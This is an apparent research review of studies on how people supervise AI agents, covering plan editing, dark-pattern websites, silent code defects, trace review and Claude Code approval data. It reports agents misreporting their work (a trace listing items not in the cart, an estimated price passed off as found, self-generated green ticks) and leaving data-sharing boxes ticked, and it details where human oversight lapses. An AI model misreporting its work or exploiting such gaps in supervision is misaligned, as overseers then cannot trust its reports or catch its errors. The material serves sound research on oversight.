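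The measure has a weakness, because scores depended on the text of the plan while the question was about the outcome. On two tasks, someone who predicted the outcome well would have scored badly. The plan for the credit card task was rated 3, so trusting it counted as a mistake, but the fully automatic agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan was rated 5, so trusting it counted as correct, although the automatic agent succeeded only 6% of the time.

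He and colleagues also measured trust in the finished result, which avoids this mismatch. Scores were higher, at 64% to 66%, but the groups again did not differ significantly. Seeing and correcting individual actions did not make people better at judging whether the task had succeeded.

The experiment also didn't vary risk and plan quality separately. The three tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskier all had flawed plans, and the three less risky ones all had good plans. The results therefore can't show whether people would be better at judging a flawed plan when little is at stake, or whether high stakes would make them more careful with a good one.

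The comparison of execution also has a selection problem. When He and colleagues analysed the effect of supervising execution, they left out tasks in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. This kept bad edits from obscuring the effect of later supervision, but it removed failures from only the two groups that could edit plans. The exclusion raised the average success rate from 47% to 50% in the plan-only group and from 56% to 58% in the group that both edited plans and supervised execution. The unfiltered rates better indicate what happens when a product lets people edit plans.

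### Whether the two experiments conflict

The two studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues found that agents misbehaved less often under plan-based strategies, while a study by He and colleagues found that editing a plan did not make people better at judging it. An applicant who can't tell whether a plan is sound may still prevent a disclosure by adding one sentence about her relatives to it.

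The two studies also made different comparisons. In all four of He and colleagues' groups, the agent worked from a written plan, and only the person's part in the plan varied. Chen and colleagues compared plan-based strategies with other ways of supervising, so their result could reflect the plan itself, the person's contribution to it, or both.

If the written plan keeps the agent on course by itself, the benefit would remain even when users approve it without reading. Shayegani and colleagues' tests offer little support for this explanation, since models that planned more fully did not consistently go wrong less often. If the benefit instead comes from what users add, it would disappear once they started clicking "Approve" out of habit. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by comparing an agent with no plan, one with a plan the user never sees, one with a plan the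 user can read but not change, and one with a plan the user can edit.

He and colleagues' tasks gave users little opportunity to add anything of their own. The task description already stated what the fictional customer wanted, so participants mainly had to find technical flaws, such as two trades in one step. Only the loan applicant knows whether she minds the lender having her diagnosis, and neither her request nor the plan includes that information. Participants' failure to find flaws in a plan's structure is weak evidence about how well she can state that preference.

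The results conflict when the original plan is already good. In the alarm task, editing led to more wrong alarms, which are also problematic actions, though minor ones. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo and may write fewer flawed plans, so users would have more good plans to spoil. Part of the damage may have come from the unusual rule that each main step becomes one action, which ordinary users of a web agent don't have to learn. A safer form of plan review might leave the steps to the agent and ask the applicant to set limits, such as which data the agent may share and with whom.

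An agent with an excellent plan still needs a lot of supervision. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. For example, an agent might follow a perfect plan for the loan form but enter the applicant's yearly income in the monthly box.

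## Experiments on whether people notice an agent's mistakes

If an agent enters an applicant's yearly income in the monthly box, she can correct it only if she notices the mistake. Researchers have tested whether people notice such mistakes while an agent browses, just before they hand over code it has written, and after it has returned a finished answer. Participants missed many errors in all three situations, and they often felt sure they had checked enough.

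### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (September 2025) first tested six agents without supervision on 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites built for the study. Each site contained one dark pattern, such as a countdown timer or a confusingly worded consent box. Two of the agents, Operator and Claude Computer Use, were products designed to operate a screen. The other four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that controlled a browser through a toolkit called Browser Use.

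All six agents got past dark patterns that used urgency, scarcity claims, social proof and shaming, but usually without recognising them. An agent could avoid a countdown timer just by buying a product that didn't have one, so an agent that took the first reasonably priced item could succeed by luck. No agent explicitly recognised a dark pattern in more than six of the 16 tasks.

Agents often carried on even after noticing a problem. One site had a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data with advertisers, much like the one on the loan form. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the box but left it ticked because it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". Another site slipped an extra product into the shopping cart, and Claude 3.7 saw the duplicate but went to the checkout anyway.

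Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the dark patterns and pausing to ask the user about the other five, all of which involved sharing personal data or opening an account. The researchers therefore chose it for the second part of the study, in which 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. Nobody told the participants that the study was about dark patterns.

The supervision was simpler than in the real product. Participants watched a recorded video of Operator doing the task, with its plan in one panel and the browser in another. They could pause the video to think or skip the task if they disagreed with an action. Letting the video run counted as approval.

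### What supervision improved on

The researchers report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people supervising Operator were less likely to fall for a dark pattern than people doing the same task by themselves. This comparison doesn't include an unsupervised agent, so it can't show that adding a supervisor made Operator safer.

The published rates also show a smaller improvement. When supervising, people avoided the dark pattern more often in 10 tasks, equally often in four (100% in both conditions), and less often in two. The average avoidance rate across the 16 tasks rose from 72% to 85%.

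If a pause counts as safe, Operator failed none of the tasks when it worked alone. The five tasks in which it had paused were the ones in which supervisors did worst:

| Dark pattern | What the site did | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default | Ticked a box for sharing data with advertisers | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | Worded a consent box so that its meaning was hard to work out | 45% | 82% |
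| Forced disclosure | Made subscribers share their data with partners | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | Put a data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | Blocked commenting until the user opened an account | 40% | 25% |

The experiment also can't show that people made Operator less safe. These figures might suggest it, because an agent that pauses and gets no answer discloses nothing. But a real pause requires the user to say yes, whereas participants here could approve a disclosure by doing nothing. Avoiding the last three patterns also meant abandoning the task, and someone who wants to post a comment may reasonably decide to open an account.

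Each rate comes from about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by roughly nine percentage points. For social proof, the fall from 100% to 91% under supervision comes from one participant. The larger differences for the ticked box and the trick question are harder to attribute to chance.

Supervisors who avoided a dark pattern also hadn't necessarily noticed it. Participants often skipped a task as soon as anything unexpected happened, such as Operator failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Skipping was easy because the personal data was fictional and nobody needed the products. In other tasks, Operator may have avoided the dark pattern itself. It had dealt with the extra product in the cart when it ran alone, so the supervisors' perfect score on that task is weak evidence of their own vigilance.

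When people supervised the agent, they said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but it goes in the opposite direction from the avoidance rates, so a developer who measured only avoidance would conclude that supervision had made people more alert.

### Attentional tunnelling

The researchers attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate so closely on one thing that they miss other relevant things. The supervisors followed Operator's path through a page and overlooked the rest. Four participants said they looked only at the product Operator selected, and two inspected only the browser tab it opened. Another said of the product Operator clicked, "I did not even see other ones."

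The split screen made this harder to avoid because a supervisor had to read the plan in one panel, find the matching action in the other, and look back before the next action began. Eight of the 22 participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. The display also showed what Operator did without explaining why, so 13 participants had to guess its reasons. A supervisor who is working out whether the agent chose the cheapest product has less attention for the small print beside it.

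On the loan form, one panel might read "Filling in page three" while the other shows numbers appearing in boxes. The applicant can confirm that the panels match without asking why the lender wants her relatives' phone numbers.

Every supervisor used the same split-screen display, so it is unclear how much of the tunnelling came from that layout. Watching someone else's cursor might narrow attention on any layout. The researchers suggest placing the agent's reasons and warnings on the web page itself, but they didn't test this.

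Participants did pay attention when Operator explicitly asked them to, and they almost always examined an order before approving it. But by then Operator had already chosen the product. A final order page shows the chosen product and its price, not the products Operator passed over. A supervisor can check that the order matches Operator's choice but can't tell from that page whether the choice was good.

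One participant accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised that the bags might be smaller than the alternatives. He said he wouldn't have chosen them. Another participant wanted the agent to show its top three options and let her decide before it went on. Users would then make the choice while the alternatives are still on the screen.

On the loan form, a summary before "Submit" might list the relatives' numbers without showing that those boxes were optional. The site may also have received the numbers already, whereas the shoppers could still cancel the order.

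### Silent and visible failures

A supervisor who skips a task when something looks odd can miss mistakes that look normal. *Looks Fine to Me* tested what happens with such mistakes. The task was programming rather than operating a screen, so the results apply only indirectly to computer-use agents. Participants could read the agent's code at their own pace and repair it before handing it over, and no mistake could reach an outside website in the meantime.

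The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old and knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. The researchers planted the errors, so every participant faced the same ones.

Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before handing it over. Silent defects passed these checks. Visible failures did not, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Since nobody could finish with a failing program, the high success with visible failures resulted partly from the experiment's design. How people handled the silent defects is more informative.

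They fixed 28 of 71, or 39%. In one task, the agent's program for adding up customers' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example didn't necessarily expose the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

The researchers traced where the checking broke down:

1. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks.
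2. In 40, they examined something specific to the task. Many others reran the example or asked the agent to check its own code.
3. In 35, they produced evidence that showed the defect.
4. In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, they fixed the defect. Participants fixed another two without this kind of targeted checking.

Most of the failures therefore happened after people had decided to check. On the loan form, an applicant may carefully compare her income with her payslip without considering whether the lender should have her hospital bill.

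Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Signs of careful checking

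The researchers also looked for signs of careful checking that software could detect. They recorded keystrokes and cursor movements, tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses, and measured heart rate and breathing with a watch.

When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have used the pauses to read and think. Keystrokes per minute and the distance the cursor travelled didn't distinguish success from failure.

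Successful tasks also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. A reviewer who pauses for a long time may also be distracted, for example by a phone call, rather than thinking about the task.

The eye-movement results were contradictory. Participants as a whole looked at fewer separate points per minute when they fixed a defect. But the 16 who fixed one silent defect and missed the other looked at more points per minute during the task in which they fixed the defect. The watch measurements showed no reliable difference.

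People's ratings of their own checking were much more useful for comparing one person's work across tasks than for comparing different people, because people use such scales differently. Those 16 participants rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they fixed the defect.

### How scrutiny changed over repeated use

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first round and 54% in the second. They did some additional checking about 92% of the time in both rounds, so the improvement didn't come from checking more often.

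Between the rounds, participants saw which of their first three programs were wrong. This feedback may improve supervision, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the gain. Each person also saw the three kinds of program in the same order in both rounds, which could have helped anyone who noticed the pattern. An applicant who uses an agent for a single loan form gets no practice and isn't shown which mistakes she missed.

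Visible failures had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct program in between. The silent defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. However, the 11 cases came from just six people, too few to establish how quickly scrutiny fades.

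If the caution prompted by a mistake fades after one success, an early mistake by a computer-use agent would offer little protection against later ones. An applicant might catch a misspelled street name on page one of a form, check page two closely, find nothing wrong, and relax before page three.

### Reviewing the work afterwards

Someone who returns to a finished task can read the trace at their own pace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, published in February 2026, reports three studies of whether reading the trace afterward helps people find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system, or displays based on its traces.

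In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plans, watch the browser and try again, so a wrong result was a failure by both the person and the agent.

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

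The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or had technical faults. Nobody tested the agent alone on these tasks, so the number of errors people prevented is unknown. Participants also had little time for each task because they ran three at once, although many said they would want to do other things while an agent worked.

The single failure with the pizza came from an incorrect trace. A participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries, and the trace listed three items in the order. The participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

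In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one instead. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The prices also varied by day, and people disagreed about whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter count would have found more errors.

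Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed unlikely. An estimated ticket price looks like any other price, so it gives these readers no reason to open the details.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

The researchers next designed three shorter kinds of trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A citation trace was a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw finished answers from an agent based on GPT-4o and judged whether each was correct. They could also say that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct on some tasks.

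| Trace design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

With the flowchart, participants failed to recognise most of the wrong answers. When they accepted one, they often explained that the process looked reasonable. One participant wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

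A sensible sequence of steps shows only that the agent attempted the right things. It may still have read the wrong price on the right website. A flowchart for the loan application could list the steps as "Open form, enter income, complete optional questions, submit", and this would be accurate even for a run in which the agent disclosed the applicant's diagnosis. Shorter summaries are more likely to leave out the detail that was wrong.

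The evidence in a trace could also mislead people. Some accepted an answer because the trace included screenshots for it, even though they hadn't opened them all. A screenshot can show that a page exists, but it doesn't prove that the agent read the page correctly.

Because the specification left out the process, participants using it sometimes felt lost. They consulted the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation trace. The specification was also the slowest design, although the recorded times include thinking aloud and typing answers.

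The comparison is too weak to rank the designs with confidence. Each design was tested on its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only 23 judgements per design, and the flowchart and the specification differ by six judgements, or 26 percentage points. Even if the tasks had been equally hard and every judgement independent, that difference would have a margin of error of about 28 points.

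### Listing what the agent assumed

Participants especially liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. An ordinary trace records what the agent did, but many assumptions involve no action. On the aquarium's website, where residents of Washington state had to tick a box to get their price, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state. Leaving the box unticked added no step to the trace for a reviewer to question. On the website of a children's museum, which showed all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state, again taking the easier path.

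A line reading "Assumed that you agree to share data with the lender's partners" would let the applicant object to the ticked data-sharing box on the loan form, even if she never saw the page.

A list of assumptions also reminds the reviewer that the agent could have done something else. One participant pointed out that citations let a reader check the sources the agent used but not the ones it ignored. The specification could also show that the agent had failed to find something, whereas the other designs tended to look equally complete whether it had succeeded or not.

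The experiment didn't test assumptions separately from requirements, so the effect of assumptions alone on accuracy is unknown. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand. To write such a list itself, an agent would first have to recognise its own assumptions, and in most of the failed runs Shayegani and colleagues read, GPT-4.1 didn't recognise that anything was wrong.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

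For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was uncertain, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a standard Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced which tasks appeared with which interface, so this comparison is fairer than the one between the three designs. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the usual spread of the scores:

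d = (average with new interface − average with standard trace) / s

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1))

Here s is the combined standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. For two separate sets of judgements, df is the total number of judgements minus two. The second formula reduces d slightly because d tends to be too large in small samples.

For example, when participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the standard trace and 230 seconds with the new interface. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives a d of −0.67. Correcting for the small sample of 26 judgements gives a g of −0.65. The minus sign means participants were faster with the new interface. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

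| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to either. The interval for participants' confidence only just excludes zero. The analysis of missed errors treats several judgements by the same person as independent, which probably makes its interval too narrow.

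The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. They also rejected two of the 24 right answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface, and this difference accounts for the whole increase in accuracy from 73% to 77%.

The new interface was therefore probably more convenient, but it may have made mistakes more dangerous. A confident reviewer has less reason than an unsure one to check the lender's website again before relying on the result.

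The green ticks are a likely cause of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own trace, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. A reviewer could mistake the tick for an independent check. One participant objected that the ticks made the system look completely certain. Other participants checked what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

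Several features of the study make its catch rates hard to apply to everyday use. Participants could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. They also knew their job was to judge correctness. Outside an experiment, they might not make the effort to check a low-stakes task, as several of them said.

The agent in this study used GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than people whose agents rarely fail.

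All these reviewers judged answers to questions, and they lost only time if they rejected one. A loan applicant would need to see the agent's assumptions before the agent sends the page. Participants asked for a way to change an assumption and have the agent act on the change, but the researchers didn't build or test this feature.

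## Records of when users step in

Usage records show when people step in if nobody has planted an error or asked them to look for one. Researchers can rarely use these records to count the errors people missed, as they did in the experiments on noticing mistakes. Two sets of records appeared in February 2026, one from a university study of web browsing and one from Anthropic's logs of its programming agent, Claude Code.

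### CowCorpus

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Ten tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, were the same for everyone, and each participant chose the other ten. The agent ran on GPT-4o in a Chrome extension called CowPilot, which highlights each action before taking it. The user can let the action go ahead, pause the agent or take over the browser at any time.

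The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, covers 400 tasks with a reported 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps. The human total doesn't fit the averages in the same paper, which are 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per self-chosen task, or about 500 in total. The agent's averages roughly match its reported total. Users therefore took about a third of all steps according to the reported totals, or about a sixth according to the averages.

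Most of these tasks had low stakes. Of the tasks participants chose themselves, 58% involved looking up information and about 5% involved shopping or booking. The participants were aged 20 to 30 and familiar with AI agents. They could attempt each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so some of the worst runs may be missing from the data.

Participants said they often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake, such as choosing a location filter before it had finished searching for a product, or was stuck repeating a useless action. They also helped it with captchas, drop-down menus and pages that failed to load. Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat.

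Other interventions concerned preferences. Participants who asked for toothpaste often named a brand only after seeing the agent go against their preference. This is a problem for plan review, because a person can't write down a preference she hasn't thought of yet. The loan applicant may not realise that she minds sharing her relatives' phone numbers until she sees the boxes for them.

### Four styles of stepping in

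Guo and colleagues described each user with four measures:

- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. An unbroken run of human steps counts as one intervention.
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Position** is the average point at which the human steps fall, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end.
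- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step.

Suppose filling in the loan form takes 20 steps. The applicant clears the relatives' numbers at steps 9 and 10, lets the agent continue, and clicks "Submit" herself at step 20. She has intervened twice in 20 steps, so the frequency is 10%. She took three steps and the agent took 17, so the intensity is 3/17, or 18%. The average position of her steps is 0.65, and the handback rate is 50% because the agent continued after only one of the two interventions.

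An algorithm then sorted the 20 users into four groups by these measures.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No typical point | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | The user usually keeps control and finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
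| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user returns control to the agent |

The researchers grouped users with k-means, an algorithm that always produces the number of groups specified, and they chose four. The groups average five people each, so the styles are a convenient description of these users rather than evidence that four natural types exist.

The measures also don't show how closely each person was watching. A hands-off user who reads every page and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't paying attention.

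### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues trained AI models to predict, before each agent action, whether the user would step in. The model estimates

P(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is 1 if the user intervenes at step t, oₜ is the current screenshot and accessibility tree, âₜ is the action the agent proposes, and τₜ₋₁ is the history of the task. Its answer is either to ask the user or to let the agent continue. The researchers left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict, and trained on 1,247 steps. They tested the models on another 251, of which users had intervened at 37.

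Since interventions are rare, a model can be right about most steps by never expecting one. The researchers therefore added a Perfect Timing Score, which rewards a request at the exact step where the user intervened and penalises earlier, unneeded requests:

PTS = σ(I − α · Σ dᵢ²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

I is 1 if the model asks at the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each dᵢ is the number of steps between an earlier request and the user's intervention, and α, normally 0.2, sets the size of the penalty. Dividing by σ(1) gives a perfect prediction a score of 1.

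For example, if the user intervenes at step 6 and the model makes requests at steps 3, 5 and 6, the two early requests are three steps and one step away. The squared distances add up to 9 + 1 = 10, so the penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The score is σ(1 − 2) / σ(1) = 0.269 / 0.731, or about 0.37. Without the request at step 3, the score would be about 0.94, because squaring penalizes distant requests far more than near ones.

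The printed formula doesn't match how the researchers scored missed interventions. If the model never asks, I is 0 and there is no penalty, so the score should be σ(0) / σ(1), or about 0.68, but the published score is 0. Guo and colleagues must have applied another rule, perhaps that a task without any request scores 0. They don't state the rule, so nobody can recompute the published scores from the formula alone.

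Unlike a safety measure, the score also penalises requests made before the user's intervention but not those made after it. On the loan form, a question two steps before the agent clicks "Next" could still prevent the disclosure, but a question one step after the click would be too late. The score measures how closely a model imitates the user's timing, which matters for avoiding annoying interruptions but is of little use for judging whether the model would prevent harm.

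### How well the predictions worked

The published rates make it possible to work out how many requests each model made on the 251 test steps.

| Model or rule | Requests | Matching one of the 37 interventions | Step accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
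| Gemma 27B, before training | 221 | 34 | 23.9% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

Guo and colleagues report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4% to 63.4%. These figures are percentage-point gains in step accuracy over untrained models that did very badly. Before training, Gemma asked at almost every step, so it was wrong about most of them. Never asking would have produced the same 61.4-point improvement over untrained Gemma without any training data.

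Trained Gemma is still more useful than that rule. Half of its requests came at a step where the user did intervene, compared with 18% of Claude's. It made eight unneeded requests and Claude made 55, so trained Gemma is much better if the aim is to interrupt people less. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, while Claude missed 25.

The trained model's timing score was 0.303 and Claude's was 0.293, a difference too small to mean much. Claude's score fell to 0.164 when the researchers let it reason before answering, and to 0.149 when they instead gave it two examples. The F1 score combines the share of interventions found with the share of requests that were correct. Trained Gemma's F1 score was 0.302. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.318 with examples and reasoning, although its timing score was lower.

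The test set is also small. Finding eight of 37 interventions gives a rate of 22%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 37%, even if every step were independent. The commercial models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do better.

Adapting the predictions to a user's style gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, separately on data from each of the three groups that intervened. For hands-on and collaborative users, the version trained on their own group predicted best. For takeover users, the version trained on hands-on users did better than their own, probably because the takeover data contained only 11 intervention steps.

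### PlowPilot

Guo and colleagues tested the predictions in use by building them into PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that asks for input only when it predicts the user will intervene. Participants rated it on six seven-point scales, including whether it matched their preferences and whether they felt in control. The average rating was 36.8% higher than CowPilot's. The paper's abstract instead reports a 26.5% increase in usefulness.

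Only 16 people rated PlowPilot. The researchers invited the original 20 participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 others who had used neither PlowPilot nor the version it was supposed to improve on. The four who returned had already done the same kind of session, which could have made the second one easier.

Guo and colleagues combined the two groups after finding no significant difference between them, but with four people in one group, the test could detect only very large differences. For two of the six scales, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so it may have been below the usual threshold of 0.05.

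Percentages are also a poor way to compare such ratings, because they depend on the number the scale starts from. Agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on the scale from 1 to 7, an increase of 30%. If the scale were numbered from 0 to 6, the same answers would give an increase of 39%.

Participants gave PlowPilot 5.75 out of 7 for avoiding unnecessary interruptions. This is an encouraging sign for user comfort, and it agrees with the trained Gemma model's low number of unneeded requests. But the ratings don't show whether more mistakes got through, because a user who misses an error the agent never asked about may still rate the session highly.

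### When people step in and when they should

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) write on the project website for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that the system "asks at the right moments". In CowCorpus, the right moments are those when a user intervened. If the agent enters a user's diagnosis on an application and she doesn't notice, the record marks that step as one where the agent should have continued. A model trained on this record learns not to ask on similar pages.

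Many users miss moments when they should step in. A dataset made from people's interventions in the coding experiment would treat most of the silent defects they failed to fix as cases where the agent needed no help. It would contain no label for a harmful action that everyone missed, and it would count mistaken interventions as correct.

If agents attempt 100 unneeded disclosures, users who watch closely might stop 30. A model that perfectly predicted when those users step in would prompt them at those 30 moments and get a timing score of 1, but the other 70 disclosures would still go ahead. Users would be able to do other work until prompted, but intervention success would remain at 30%.

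People can also react late. If the agent makes a mistake at step 4 and the user realizes it at step 6, the record shows an intervention at step 6, although the agent should have asked at step 4. Takeover and hands-on users tended to step in late in the task. An agent that imitated them would reproduce the delay, and on a form that submits each page separately, it might ask about page three after submitting it.

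Learning from users could still improve safety if the model combines many people's experience. One applicant may object to sharing relatives' numbers, while another doesn't notice the boxes that ask for them. A model trained on both could learn to ask every applicant about those boxes. Adapting the model to each user might remove this advantage, because a model adapted to an inattentive person would learn that she rarely objects.

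A better dataset would have independent raters mark where in the traces a decision was needed, whether or not the user reacted. It could also record how people checked the agent's work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes recording what people hand over, which checks they make afterwards and when they take back control. The method hasn't been tested yet, but it could distinguish a user who read the agent's work and accepted it from one who never looked.

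### Interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic has far more data than Guo and colleagues, but most of it concerns programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

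Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change of strategy: new users approve each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

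This explanation is plausible, but the increase doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. They may attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. If problems arise in 10% of a beginner's turns and 30% of an expert's, and every interruption is justified, a beginner who interrupts 5% of turns responds to half of the problems, while an expert who interrupts 9% responds to only 30% of them. Nobody has published the number of turns that needed an interruption. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

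The reasons for interrupting resemble those in CowCorpus. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 5%, users changed the requirements partway through. None of the common categories is specifically for preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the shares depend on its judgement of what users wanted.

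Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

On Anthropic's public API, through which other companies use its models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. About 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so agents that asked about every action would mostly be asking about things the user could undo.

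Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The records partly support the first point, because many users stop approving each step when they can. They provide less support for relying on monitoring, because they don't show how often it fails. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less attention.

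### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic believes many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

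A high approval rate can come from careful or careless review. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random has the same rate but stops only about one dangerous request.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Users may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often. A programmer can reject a sensible plan because she prefers another approach, but she has less reason to refuse a command that runs a test. The difference suggests that people use plan review to express preferences, but it doesn't show that they recognise harmful plans.

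Approval rates, including the 97% figure, also leave out requests that users have turned off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

To find out whether people approve permission requests because the requests are safe or because they don't check them carefully, Anthropic had a research company run a test with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The command never ran, even when testers approved it.

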